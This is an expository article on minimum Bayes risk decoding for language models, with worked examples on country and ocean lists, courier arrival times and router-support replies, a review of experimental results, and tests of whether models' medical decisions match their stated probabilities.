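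2. Reduce each reply to its structure, such as a set of names or the winners of 63 games.
3. Calculate the loss of each candidate answer against every sample, and average.
4. Return the candidate with the lowest average.

The average for a candidate a against the samples y_1 to y_M is

R̂(a) = (1/M) Σ L(a, y_i), summed over every sample i.

This estimates the expected loss R(a), because an outcome with probability p(y) makes up a share of roughly p(y) of the samples.

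The simplest version uses the same samples as candidates and to estimate the loss. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) explains why two separate sets are often better. The samples used to estimate the loss should represent the whole distribution, including its unlikely regions, while the candidates only need to be good answers.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers the question "Which countries border Luxembourg?" five times. Two replies name only Germany. One names Belgium and France, one names Belgium, France and the Netherlands, and one names Belgium, France, Germany and Switzerland. Under Hamming loss, each country wrongly included or omitted counts as one error.

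| Candidate | Loss against "Germany" (two replies) | Against "Belgium, France" | Against "Belgium, France, Netherlands" | Against "Belgium, France, Germany, Switzerland" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Belgium, France | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Belgium, France, Netherlands | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Belgium, France, Germany, Switzerland | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2.2 |
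| Belgium, France, Germany | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

Of the model's five replies, "Belgium, France" has the lowest average loss. The answer in the last row, "Belgium, France, Germany", has a lower average loss, although the model never gave it. Each of its three countries appears in three of the five replies, and the other two countries appear in one each. Listing every country named in at least half the replies gives the lowest average loss of any list, and in this case it also gives the correct answer.

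### Choosing a sample or building an answer

Choosing the best sample works with any loss that a program can calculate, but it can only return an answer that the model wrote.

Building an answer from all the samples removes that limit. It can also require less computation, since choosing among M samples takes about M² comparisons, while building a set takes one count per item. Tomov and colleagues point out that this is possible only after each reply has been converted into a structure. A program can count how many lists include Belgium, but it has no comparable way to average five paragraphs of prose.

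An answer built from samples must obey the rules of the task. For a bracket, the dynamic program described earlier can find the best consistent answer from the win frequencies in the samples. If the user needs prose, another step has to turn the structure back into text, and Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impractical for some tasks.

### From speech and translation to majority voting

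Speech recognition researchers were using MBR decoding by 2000, according to *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks* (Jinnai, 2026). *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation* (Kumar and Byrne, 2004) applied it to Chinese-to-English translation, using losses that compared translations by their words, by how the words lined up with the original, or by grammatical structure. The same translation model could therefore produce different output depending on which loss was used.

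Interest revived when neural networks became the standard approach to machine translation. The usual method was beam search, which searches approximately for the mode by writing an output token by token and keeping several of the most probable partial outputs at each step. But the mode was often useless. *Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2019 study in which the most probable translation was often an empty string. One possible reason is that a sentence's many acceptable translations share the probability between them, while there is only one empty string.

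Majority voting is a special case of MBR decoding. Under exact-match loss, a candidate's average loss is

R̂(a) = 1 − (share of samples identical to a),

and the most common answer has the lowest average. For Luxembourg, that answer is "Germany". Bertsch and colleagues use this to explain self-consistency, a popular method in which a model reasons through a question several times and the most frequent final answer wins. Its inventors found that it worked best when they sampled in a way that stayed close to the model's own probabilities. That makes sense if the votes are estimates of those probabilities. Combining a model's rankings of shuffled lists into a Kemeny ranking is MBR decoding too, with Kendall distance as the loss.

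Voting on whole answers stops working when there are too many possible answers. A thousand sampled brackets may all be different, so each gets one vote. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, note the same problem with long texts, where a model will probably write any given string only once. Hamming loss can still distinguish between the brackets, because they agree on many individual games.

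### Means and medians for numerical answers

When the answer is a number, a simple formula gives the answer with the lowest expected loss. As with squared rank error, the expected squared error is the variance plus the answer's squared distance from the mean, so the mean is best. For absolute error, a small increase in the answer adds to the error for every outcome below it and subtracts the same amount for every outcome above it. The expected error is therefore lowest at the median, where half the probability lies on each side.

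*Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model guessing the star rating of a product review. The model assigns a probability of 0.3 to one star, 0.3 to three stars and 0.4 to five.

| Answer | Chance of being exactly right | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (mode) | 0.4 | 1.8 | 6.0 |
| 3 (median) | 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
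| 3.2 (mean) | 0 | 1.44 | 2.76 |

They tested these rules on three sizes of PaLM 2, an older Google model, using 16 samples per question. When the models rated the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5, taking the mean instead of decoding greedily reduced the root-mean-square error from 1.078 to 1.028 for the smallest model and from 0.628 to 0.610 for the largest. On Amazon star ratings, taking the median reduced the average absolute error from 0.495 to 0.474 for the smallest model but only from 0.294 to 0.291 for the largest. The larger models' samples sometimes varied less, which left less for the mean or median to correct.

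The mean can still be a bad answer when the model's distribution is distorted. *TRACT* (2025) notes that ordinary fine-tuning can leave large numerical errors even when the mean is used. If the right rating is 4, such training treats 5 and 1 as equally wrong. To address this, Lukasik and other colleagues trained models on the squared error of the mean in 2025, and *REAL* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning for models that grade text.

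Sampling also increases the computation needed for each number, as *RELISH* (2026) notes. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) tries to avoid this extra computation by predicting the mean and median of a model's samples from its internal activations instead of drawing the samples.

### Tests on sets, graphs and other structures

Tomov and colleagues ran the broadest test of built answers, covering five kinds of structure. They used four small open models, Google's Gemma 3 (4B and 12B) and Alibaba's Qwen 3 (4B and 30B-A3B). Each model answered every question 20 times at its default settings.

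| Task | Structure | Loss | Built answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia with one correct answer | Single label | Exact match | Most common answer |
| Questions with several correct answers | Set | Hamming | Every item in at least half the replies |
| Summaries of news articles | Graph of relations, such as "Paris is the capital of France" | Hamming, counting relations | Every relation in at least half the replies |
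| Translation from Finnish to English | Embedding, a list of numbers representing a text's meaning | Cosine distance, based on the angle between two embeddings | Average embedding, rescaled to length 1 |
| Questions answered with stated probabilities | Probability distribution over answers | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Average of the 20 distributions |

On questions with several correct answers, the built set had the lowest Hamming loss for every model.

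| Hamming loss | Beam search | Most common set | Best sample | Built set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.892 | 0.856 | 0.838 | 0.729 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.674 | 0.692 | 0.674 | 0.601 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.953 | 0.913 | 0.917 | 0.858 |
| Qwen 3 30B-A3B | 0.581 | 0.563 | 0.551 | 0.525 |

The built set's loss was 10% to 18% lower than beam search's and 5% to 13% lower than the best sample's. The second comparison is fairer because both methods use the same 20 replies.

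F1 hardly changed. It rose from 0.548 with beam search to 0.576 for Gemma 3 4B, and by at most 0.003 for the other three models. Leaving doubtful items out of an answer can lower its Hamming loss, but it improves F1 much less.

The largest relative gains were on graphs and stated probabilities. Graphs built from the samples had 17% to 26% less Hamming loss than those from beam search, and averaged distributions had 19% to 28% less Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference probabilities. This divergence heavily penalises an answer that gives almost no probability to something true, and averaging 20 replies makes that mistake less common.

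The gains disappeared on trivia questions with one correct answer. For a single label, building an answer, choosing the best sample and taking a majority vote are equivalent. Their error rate was within half a percentage point of beam search's for every model, and slightly higher for two of them.

In translation, the average embedding was 4% to 5% closer to the reference translation than beam search's output was. Since users need text rather than an embedding, Tomov and colleagues returned the sampled translation closest to that average. On COMET, a standard measure of translation quality, this scored the same as beam search for all four models.

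Results on other measures were mixed. For every model, either greedy decoding or contrastive search achieved a higher F1 than the built graph. But when the researchers turned the graphs back into text, the summaries from built graphs were the most consistent with the original articles, scoring 0.02 to 0.05 higher than beam search on a scale from 0 to 1.

The method generally helps most on the loss it minimises. Bertsch and colleagues describe the same pattern in earlier work on translation, where the faults of the measure used in MBR decoding also affected the output. For example, using COMET as the score led to more errors in names and numbers, because COMET is not very sensitive to them.

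The gains were also largest when a model's 20 replies differed most. If all the replies are the same, every method returns the same answer. This may limit the benefit for stronger models, whose replies more often agree. However, the largest model in the test still improved on every structure except single labels.

### What the average loss reveals

The calculation also gives the average loss of the returned answer, which is 1.6 for Luxembourg. No other answer has a smaller average distance to the samples, so the true answer must be at least that far from them on average. The five replies therefore contain at least 1.6 errors each on average, which someone could work out without knowing the borders.

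The reverse doesn't hold. Five identical replies have an average loss of zero, and they may all be wrong.

Tomov and colleagues compared this figure with seven other measures of uncertainty. It predicted the answer's quality best on four of the five structures and was competitive on single labels. Daheim and colleagues found that a similar figure could help determine when a translation system should abstain, which is useful when the task doesn't require an answer.

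### How many samples are enough?

For a set, sampling errors mostly affect items whose inclusion matters little. An item with a true probability of 0.6 belongs in the answer under Hamming loss, but it will appear in fewer than half of 20 samples about 13% of the time. Leaving it out adds only 0.2 expected errors. Leaving out an item with a probability of 0.9 would add 0.8, but the chance of that happening is less than one in a million. This fits the finding by Tomov and colleagues that more samples kept improving the sets, but a few were already enough to beat beam search.

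Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, derive a general limit on the error. They measure the shortfall between the score of the returned answer and the best achievable score, on a scale from 0 to 1, when people's answers are the standard. With n samples, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

shortfall ≤ 3√(log(1/δ)/n) + (36/n)√(d log d) + 2W.

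Here d is the number of dimensions needed to represent an answer, and W is a distance between the model's distribution and the distribution of human answers. For large n the sampling error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many samples. The number of possible texts doesn't appear in the formula, which helps explain how a few dozen samples can be useful when there are too many possible answers to list.

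The proof assumes that the score is an inner product, which is calculated by multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. Hamming loss meets this condition after rescaling, if each list has a 1 for every included item and a −1 for every excluded one, but COMET does not.

The formula is more informative about the rate of improvement than about the shortfall at any practical number of samples. With 20 samples and δ = 0.05, the first term alone is 1.16, which exceeds the largest possible shortfall. The derivation also requires the best answer to be among the candidates, but the samples may never include it. If the five replies about Luxembourg matched the model's distribution exactly, the best sample would still have an expected loss of 1.8 after a million draws, while the built answer would have 1.6.

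Jinnai and colleagues weight each distinct sample by the model's probability for it instead of by how often it was drawn. Suppose one translation has a probability of 0.3 and two others have 0.1 each, and five draws produce them two, two and one times. Counting gives them weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Rescaling their probabilities to sum to one gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which preserves the model's ratio of three to one to one. Counting needed about twice as many samples to get equally close to the model's distribution.

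This requires token probabilities. It also strengthens any tendency the model has to give short outputs too much probability, so the researchers added a correction for length. For structured answers, the program would also have to add up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer.

### The cost in computing

If generating one reply takes G units of compute and comparing two replies takes U, choosing the best of N samples takes about GN + UN². Twenty samples require 20 generations and 400 comparisons. Comparing sets takes almost no compute, so generation accounts for most of the total. But if another neural network judges each pair of texts, the comparisons can take more compute than the generations. Jinnai notes that faster algorithms cut the number of comparisons to around N log N, although the total compute is still much higher than for beam search.

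Jinnai's speech experiments show that additional samples can quickly become less useful. On clear recordings of audiobooks, OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 got 3.6% to 3.7% of words wrong with beam search, 3.1% with MBR decoding on four samples and 2.9% on 64. But for two of the six models tested, MBR decoding did worse than beam search with four samples and about as well as the best beam search setting with 64.

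MBR decoding clearly failed in one case, raising Whisper's word error rate from 38% to 57% on recordings of meetings with added noise. Jinnai had chosen transcripts by BLEU, a measure of overlapping phrases, instead of word error rate, because MBR decoding tends to inflate whatever score it optimises. Choosing by BLEU makes the successes more convincing, but it also means these transcripts were not selected for the fewest wrong words.

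### Comparing replies with something other than each other

*Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (Daheim and Gurevych, June 2026) describes a refinement that needs fewer comparisons when the uncertainty is about a hidden choice among a few options, such as what score a paper deserves in peer review. The method rates each draft review for quality and for how well it fits each possible score, then averages the ratings, weighting them by the scores' probabilities. With 20 drafts and five possible scores, this takes 100 evaluations instead of 400.

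They also tried a more cautious rule, which uses conformal prediction to produce a set of scores designed to contain the right one in, say, 90% of cases, then picks the draft with the best worst-case result across that set. This could make the output worse, because a draft that is safe under every score tends to be generic. Averaging over the scores generally worked better. Both rules depend on the probabilities they start from. When the researchers asked Qwen3-14B to predict review scores without any examples, it put nearly all the probability on a single score, which leaves averaging with almost no effect.

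Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, address measures such as BLEU, which can give a different score when the candidate and reference translations are swapped. Their method calculates the score in both directions and combines the results with two other terms, one for how plausible each candidate is and one for how plausible each sample is. Four adjustable weights set the importance of each part, and ordinary MBR decoding is one setting of those weights.

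They tried nine values for each weight in 12 translation tests, with 256 candidates per sentence. The best weights depended mainly on the measure and much less on the languages. BLEU generally did better with little weight on the reversed comparison, while BERTScore, which compares meanings, did better with more. Users therefore have to tune the method for each measure. Hamming loss with equal penalties needs no such tuning, because the distance between two sets is the same in both directions.

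### When the model's distribution is wrong

MBR decoding finds an answer that is good according to the model, but the model may be wrong. If four of five replies list the Netherlands as a neighbour of Luxembourg, the built answer will include it, and sampling a thousand more replies won't remove it. Jinnai makes the same point about a model whose sentences tend to be too short. The method picks an answer near the centre of the model's distribution, so that answer will be too short as well. In the formula from Ichihara and colleagues, the error that comes from the model is the term 2W, which doesn't shrink as n grows.

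The objection is correct, but it applies equally to beam search, greedy decoding and majority voting, which all rely on the same model. MBR decoding can even correct some mistakes, though not those that most replies share. In the example with five replies, no single reply was right, but their errors differed, so the majority outvoted them.

Daheim and colleagues tried to remove some of these by drawing samples from several versions of a model. One way to get the versions is to learn, during training, how far each parameter could move without hurting performance, and then randomly draw four slightly different sets of parameter values. Another is to train the model four times from different starting points. MBR decoding then chooses as usual from the pooled samples of all four versions.

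They kept the number of comparisons equal, so that any gain would come from the variety of models rather than extra computing. When they fine-tuned Gemma 2B for English-to-German translation, BLEU rose from 19.7 with one setting to 20.9 with four random settings and 21.2 with four training runs. The root-mean-square error in rating sentence similarity fell from 0.284 to 0.271 and 0.269, respectively. Summaries of news articles were also better than with the single setting, but overall no better than those from one model trained in the ordinary way.

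With smaller translation models trained from scratch, combining separate training runs worked better than combining random variations on one set of parameters. On a German-to-English test, a single parameter setting reached a BLEU score of 34.5, four random variations reached 34.6, and four separate training runs reached 36.0. The variations apparently made much the same mistakes. Across the experiments, quality rose with how much the combined models disagreed.

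Pooling also works for unrelated models, since it needs only their outputs. On another German-to-English test, individual general-purpose models averaged a BLEU score of 24.6, while pools of two and three models reached 26.7 and 29.1. This evidence is weaker, because the pools had two and three times as many samples as a single model, and their scores were compared with the average single-model score, not the best one.

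Combining models can't remove an error they all make. Suppose three models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, but if they fail on the same questions, it is right only 80% of the time. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses the cases in between and derives limits on how much accuracy can be achieved by adding more correlated models. It also argues for choosing models both by their individual accuracy and by how their errors overlap, so a weaker model that fails on different questions can be a better addition than a stronger one that makes the same mistakes as the others.

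## Compromise answers and empty answers

Even when a model's probabilities are accurate, the answer with the least expected loss can look wrong. It may fall between two likely outcomes and resemble neither, or it may be empty.

### An average between two clusters

Suppose a courier makes two rounds a day. A parcel will arrive at 9, 10 or 11 in the morning, with probability 0.2 each, or at 5, 6 or 7 in the evening, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. Predicting the mean arrival time, 1:12 pm, gives the lowest expected squared error, even though the courier is between rounds then.

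| Predicted time | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error, in hours | Chance of being within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:12 pm (mean) | 16.0 | 3.84 | 0 |
| 11 am (median) | 20.8 | 3.40 | 0.4 |
| 10 am (middle of the morning round) | 26.2 | 3.60 | 0.6 |

The answer that minimises expected squared error falls in the gap because a miss of eight hours adds a penalty of 64, while a miss of four hours adds only 16. A program that had to choose one of the possible arrival times would return 11 am, at the edge of the morning round, because it is closest to the mean. Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025), in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, illustrate the same effect with two bell curves. They also show that a score which gives credit for near misses and almost none for distant ones moves the best answer to the middle of the larger cluster. In the table, scoring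 by the chance of being within an hour has this effect.

An answer in the gap can be a good choice. An ambulance that serves two towns may be best parked between them, even if nobody ever needs it at that spot. But someone who plans to be at home only around the predicted time should choose 10 am, since waiting at 1:12 pm is certain to fail.

### Repair steps or a warranty email

Text answers can also form clusters. In an example from Eikema and colleagues, a customer's new router drops its connection every hour. A support model must reply with either a step-by-step fix or a draft email requesting a warranty replacement, and its prompt includes the instruction "Pick one format only." Of six candidate replies, two give repair steps, three are emails, and one gives some repair steps followed by a line to send to the shop.

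Minimum Bayes risk decoding selects the mixed reply when it scores similarity with BLEURT, a neural network that rates how closely two texts agree in meaning. The mixed reply shares something with every other reply, so its average similarity is high. BLEURT compares replies only with each other, so the instruction to pick one format doesn't affect the scores. A version adapted to favour replies of the same type selects one of the emails.

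The mixed reply could win only because the model had written it as a candidate. The other five candidates all follow the instruction, so removing replies that don't would also have worked.

### How often the chosen reply is the best of its kind

Eikema and colleagues built 3,000 sets of replies to measure the effect. A third of the sets varied the purpose of a reply in a conversation, such as asking a question or making a promise. Another third varied its emotion, and the rest varied the format of an answer to an instruction. For each instruction, the open model OLMo 2 13B wrote 25 single sentences, 25 paragraphs, 25 lists and 25 tables. Pooling them imitates a model that is equally likely to use any of the four formats.

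They then selected the reply with the highest average similarity to the whole pool, and checked whether it also had the highest average similarity to replies of its own type. On held-out test sets, it did 36% of the time with BERTScore and 48% with BLEURT. A reply picked at random from that type would do so 4% of the time.

Disagreement doesn't always mean that the selected reply was a bad compromise. For the prime factors of 22, the standard method chose a sentence that gave 2 × 11 and added that 22 is therefore not prime. The best single-sentence reply gave only the factors, and both replies are fine. For a question about gravity, the standard method chose a short list between two passages of prose, which is closer to a real mixture. The test assumes that a speaker first decides on a type of reply and then words it, and Eikema and colleagues accept that a designer may not want to assume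 this.

They tried three remedies, all of which change how the method scores similarity:

- **A cut-off** counts any similarity below a threshold as zero, so a reply gets no credit for vaguely resembling many others.
- **Clustering** groups the replies by type, keeps the largest group and finds the best reply within it.
- **Weighting** multiplies each similarity score by a measure of how alike the two replies are in type.

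The last two use a neural network that the researchers trained to place replies of the same type close together. Weighting raised agreement to about 75% with BERTScore and 78% with BLEURT, and clustering did almost as well. The cut-off reached only 48% and 54%. Large gains were to be expected because the network was trained on the same categories that the test used.

Ordinary instructions are a harder test, because nobody has labelled the types of reply. The researchers drew 30 replies per prompt from OLMo 2 and used BERTScore as the basic measure. Another language model, Prometheus, then compared each selected reply with one from an older OpenAI model, either text-davinci-003 (on AlpacaEval) or GPT-4o (on MT-Bench). The table gives the share of comparisons that OLMo 2's reply won.

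| Test | Standard method | Cut-off | Clustering | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 96.5% | 96.1% | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| MT-Bench, one turn | 76.3% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 78.8% |
| MT-Bench, two turns | 71.3% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 74.4% |

The largest gain, 13.7 percentage points, came from the cut-off on one-turn MT-Bench. That test has only 80 questions, so the gain is 11 more wins. On the other two tests, the cut-off did slightly worse than the standard method. Only clustering improved all three results, by 0.5 to 3.7 points. The researchers' explanation implies larger gains on prompts whose replies vary more in type, but the results showed no clear trend. The evidence that standard similarity measures favour atypical replies is therefore stronger than the evidence that correcting this helps users.

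### An empty list of oceans

Hamming loss can also produce an empty answer. Tomov and colleagues imagine three sampled replies to the question of which oceans border the United States. One names only the Pacific, one only the Atlantic and one only the Indian Ocean. Minimizing Hamming loss means leaving out any item that appears in fewer than half of the samples. Each ocean appears in only a third, so the best answer is an empty list.

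The empty list averages one error against the three samples. Naming one ocean averages 1.33 errors, because it matches one sample and makes two errors against each of the others, including a wrong ocean and leaving out the right one. Naming all three oceans averages two errors.

Hamming loss scores the empty list as a claim that no ocean borders the country, which all three samples contradict. Tomov and colleagues instead interpret the list as the model abstaining because it is too uncertain. Against their reference answer, the Pacific and the Atlantic, the empty list makes two errors, while a sample picked at random makes 1.67 on average.

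Other losses avoid an empty answer, but don't always give a better one. Expected F1 is 0.33 for one ocean, 0.44 for two and 0.50 for all three, so maximising it means listing all three, including the Indian Ocean. If the rules require at least one ocean, the three single-ocean answers tie under Hamming loss.

Something similar happens with medical images. In *From Sampled Evidence to Radiology Reports*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a model write 32 reports for each chest X-ray and tested several ways of selecting the report most similar to the others. On the IU-Xray collection, three of these methods never correctly reported a case of any of five key findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, so their F1 on those findings was zero. This is probably because the findings were rare in the samples, so the most typical report left them out.

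### Wrong loss or missing requirement?

One response to these examples is that the loss was wrong. If a mixed reply is useless to the customer, a loss that gives it a good score doesn't describe what the customer wants. The remedies from Eikema and colleagues follow this reasoning, since they change the similarity score but still choose the reply with the best average.

Daheim and Gurevych likewise included coherence in the score when they applied their peer-review method to a mathematics tutor. They rated replies partly on how well each one fitted a teaching strategy, such as telling the student the solution. Replies chosen by averaging over the strategies beat ordinary samples 54% of the time, while those chosen by the cautious worst-case rule won only 39% of the time. The strategies considered often included giving away the solution and making generic remarks. Because these scored worst,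 the cautious rule selected replies that suited them.

The opposing view is that an answer should have to be plausible or coherent as a whole, whatever the loss. Bæk and colleagues use a method of this kind, hybrid decoding, which Lember and Koloydenko introduced for hidden Markov models. It chooses the sequence a that maximises

(1 − α) Σ log p_t(a_t) + α log p(a), summed over every position t.

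Here p_t(a_t) is the marginal probability of the state at position t, p(a) is the probability of the whole sequence, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that the user sets. The score depends only on the separate positions when α is 0 and only on the whole sequence when α is 1. For any α above 0, an impossible sequence scores minus infinity, so this method never selects one, though posterior decoding can.

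In a simulation with 100,000 positions, a small α made the sequence much more probable while barely reducing its accuracy. An α just below 1 made the sequence much more accurate and only slightly less probable. Bæk and colleagues suggest a geometric rule for choosing a value in between, which gave 0.461 here. The rule is convenient, but it doesn't depend on how much errors harm the user.

Someone who wants to keep the loss could get a similar effect by adding a bonus for an entirely correct answer. In the tournament between X, Y and Z, the impossible entry, which has Y winning the semi-final and X winning the title, averaged 0.955 points. The entry with X winning both games averaged 0.855. X has a 0.405 chance of winning both, so a bonus of a quarter of a point raises the consistent entry's average to 0.956, just above the impossible entry's. This works only for short answers. If every complete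 bracket has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, no reasonable bonus will affect the choice, and the method has to enforce the rules separately.

Coherence is therefore a sensible requirement whenever the rules of the task are known. Requiring a high probability for the whole answer is harder to justify, because every possible version of a long answer, such as the 100-item checklist, may be improbable.

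A weaker requirement is that an answer should resemble a substantial group of likely outcomes. *Modeling RNA secondary structure folding ensembles using SHAPE mapping data* (2017) describes a program that predicts how RNA molecules fold by sampling 1,000 structures and grouping similar ones. It then builds one structure per group from the base pairs that appear in more than half of that group's samples. The European weather centre, ECMWF, also gives forecasters clusters of alternative scenarios, according to its guide *Medium Range Ensemble*. If only one answer is allowed, it could be the one built from the largest group.

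### A travel plan, a diagnosis and a bracket

Suppose an assistant samples weekend trips for someone in London, each with a means of transport and a hotel. In 40% of the plans the traveller flies to Reykjavik and stays there, in 30% they take a train to Paris and stay there, and in 30% they do the same in Amsterdam. The most common transport is the train and the most common hotel location is Reykjavik, but no train goes to Iceland, so the two can't be combined. Yet this impossible trip matches a sampled plan on 1.0 of the two parts on average, more than any possible trip does.

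Counting matching parts is the wrong loss here, because a hotel is worthless to someone who can't reach it. If the percentages show which trip the traveller would like best, and no other trip will do, the answer is Reykjavik. If people who prefer Paris would enjoy Amsterdam almost as much, and vice versa, either train trip is better than Reykjavik. A plan must be feasible, but it needn't have a high probability under the model. If half the sampled plans are for hiking and half are for swimming, a mountain lake could be an excellent compromise even if no sample mentions one.

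Whether a list of diseases is a good answer depends on what it is for. If a doctor is sure that a patient has exactly one of the diseases X, Y and Z, and thinks Z very unlikely, "X and Y" cannot describe the patient, but it is a sensible list of diseases to test for. Similarly, Eikema and colleagues accept that a between-cluster answer may be appropriate when it is worded to make clear that either of two answers could be right.

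The X-ray study gives some evidence on whether to require coherence. Using the same probabilities and weights for both methods, Zhao and colleagues compared choosing among the combinations of findings that appeared in the sampled reports with deciding on each of 14 findings separately. When the weights gave rare findings as much importance as common ones, separate decisions increased the average F1 across the 14 findings by 0.04 on IU-Xray. But the number of findings listed per image rose from 1.1 to 9.8, and at most 9% of the additions were correct. F1 pooled across all findings fell by 0.22.

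With weights designed for that pooled F1, separate decisions did slightly better on average than choosing from the sampled combinations. Limiting the choice to sampled combinations gave some protection against badly chosen weights, but it can't guarantee a sensible combination, because the sampled reports may themselves be incoherent.

The bracket is the simplest of the three cases. Its rules exclude contradictory picks, and the pool's scoring rule defines the loss. An entrant who wants points has no reason beyond those points to prefer a bracket that is likely to be entirely right.

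### When a blank is useful

Leaving an answer blank is a useful way to abstain if the request allows it and the reader can tell "none" from "don't know". Those two answers need to be separate options with separate penalties. In the ocean example, the best list with at least one ocean averages 1.33 errors, so a model should say it doesn't know only if the user would prefer that reply to a list with an average of 1.33 errors.

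An empty list of diseases can be a correct answer when a doctor thinks the patient is probably healthy. If the doctor is certain that the patient has X, Y or Z, the same empty list is dangerously misleading, even though it minimizes expected Hamming loss. An accurate answer would be "one of these three, not yet known which." If the request requires a single disease, the doctor should name X or Y. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their own scoring loses this distinction, because it treats a finding the same way whether it is ruled out, uncertain or not mentioned in the report.

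In an ordinary bracket pool, leaving a game blank ignores the instruction to pick a winner and gains nothing, because a wrong pick scores no worse than a blank. If a pool accepted blanks and took away a point for each wrong pick, an entrant would do better to leave a game blank whenever the best pick had less than a 50% chance of being right.

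## Whether models' forced choices match their probabilities

Probabilities and a loss function determine which answer has the lowest expected loss. A language model may write one definite answer without using either, and a bad answer doesn't show where the mistake is.

Suppose a model advises doctors on whom to test for kidney disease. Missing a case is four times as bad as an unnecessary test, so the doctors should test anyone with more than a 20% chance of having the disease. The model advises against testing a patient whose risk is 30%. At least four faults could lead to that advice.

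| Fault | What happens in the example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate probabilities | The model puts the risk at 10% | Compare stated probabilities with how often the disease occurs |
| Stated probabilities that don't drive the choice | The model states 30%, but would give the same advice after stating 5% or 60% | Ask for probabilities and choices in separate conversations and check whether they move together |
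| A misapplied loss | The model states 30%, but recommends testing only above 50% | Find the probability at which the choice switches and compare it with 20% |
| An effect of the answer format | The model recommends testing only when that option comes first | Change the order, number or wording of the options and keep the question the same |

Two errors can also cancel out, in which case counting correct choices would miss both. For example, a model that puts this patient's risk at 10% but recommends testing anyone above 5% makes two mistakes and still gives the right advice.

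### Decisions that carry extra information

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' probabilities and decisions on four medical tasks. Two used real patient data on heart disease and diabetes, and two used cases drawn from an expert's statistical models of fever and crying in children. In one conversation, a model stated the probability that a patient had the condition. In another, it saw the same evidence and chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Separate conversations kept the stated probability from influencing the decision.

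If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about whether a patient is ill, the model's decision should add no further information. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of being ill, and 30 of them are. The model diagnoses 50 of the 100 as ill. If 15 of those 50 are ill, the same proportion as in the whole group, the decision adds no information. If 20 of them are ill, compared with 10 of the other 50, the decision reflects information that the stated probability left out. The 30% figure is perfectly calibrated in both cases, so a calibration test can't distinguish them.

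Yamin and colleagues measured the missing information by predicting each patient's condition from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together. In the example, predicting 0.3 for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.21. Predicting 0.4 for the diagnosed patients and 0.2 for the others lowers the error to 0.20, a reduction of about 5%. The table shows the reductions for the models in the study.

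| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 30% | 15.2% |

A more sensitive statistical test detected information missing from the stated probabilities in all 16 combinations of model and task, and recalibrating the probabilities didn't fix this. The researchers conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models, which is true for three of the tasks. On heart disease, however, taking the decision into account reduced the error by 10% even for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and by 22% for DeepSeek-R1. A score near zero doesn't always show that a model's decisions match its probabilities, because a model that makes the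 same decision for every patient also scores zero.

### Choices that move with the stated probability

If a model's stated probabilities guide its decisions, it should be more likely to diagnose illness when it states a higher probability of illness. The option to defer complicates this test because the model can defer instead of making either of the other two decisions.

Yamin and colleagues sorted the stated probabilities into five groups, from lowest to highest, and scored each of the three actions from 0 to 1 for how much more useful it is when the patient is ill than when the patient is well. The average score of the model's actions should rise from each group to the next. The researchers chose the scores that made the smallest of these rises as large as possible, and reported that smallest rise. If it is negative, no set of scores makes the average rise at every step.

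The result was clearly positive in 9 of the 16 combinations and compatible with zero in six others. The remaining one, Llama 4 Scout's fever decisions, showed a small but clear violation (−0.011). The averages were 0.112 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.074 for Llama 4 Scout, 0.063 for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and 0.052 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

These averages don't rank the models by how closely their decisions follow their probabilities. Suppose a model diagnoses 0%, 1%, 2%, 98% and 100% of the patients in the five groups. Its decisions follow its probabilities closely, switching sharply in the middle, but its smallest rise between neighboring groups is only 0.01.

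Both tests are necessary. A model that picks its probabilities and decisions at random passes the information test, since random decisions carry no information about who is ill. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model that passes both tests behaves like some near-rational decision-maker who believes the stated probabilities. "Near-rational" allows for random variation and almost any preferences, so researchers can use the tests without knowing the model's loss. The tests can't prove that a model holds the beliefs it states, and a sophisticated enough deceiver could pass them.

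### One belief behind sixteen answers

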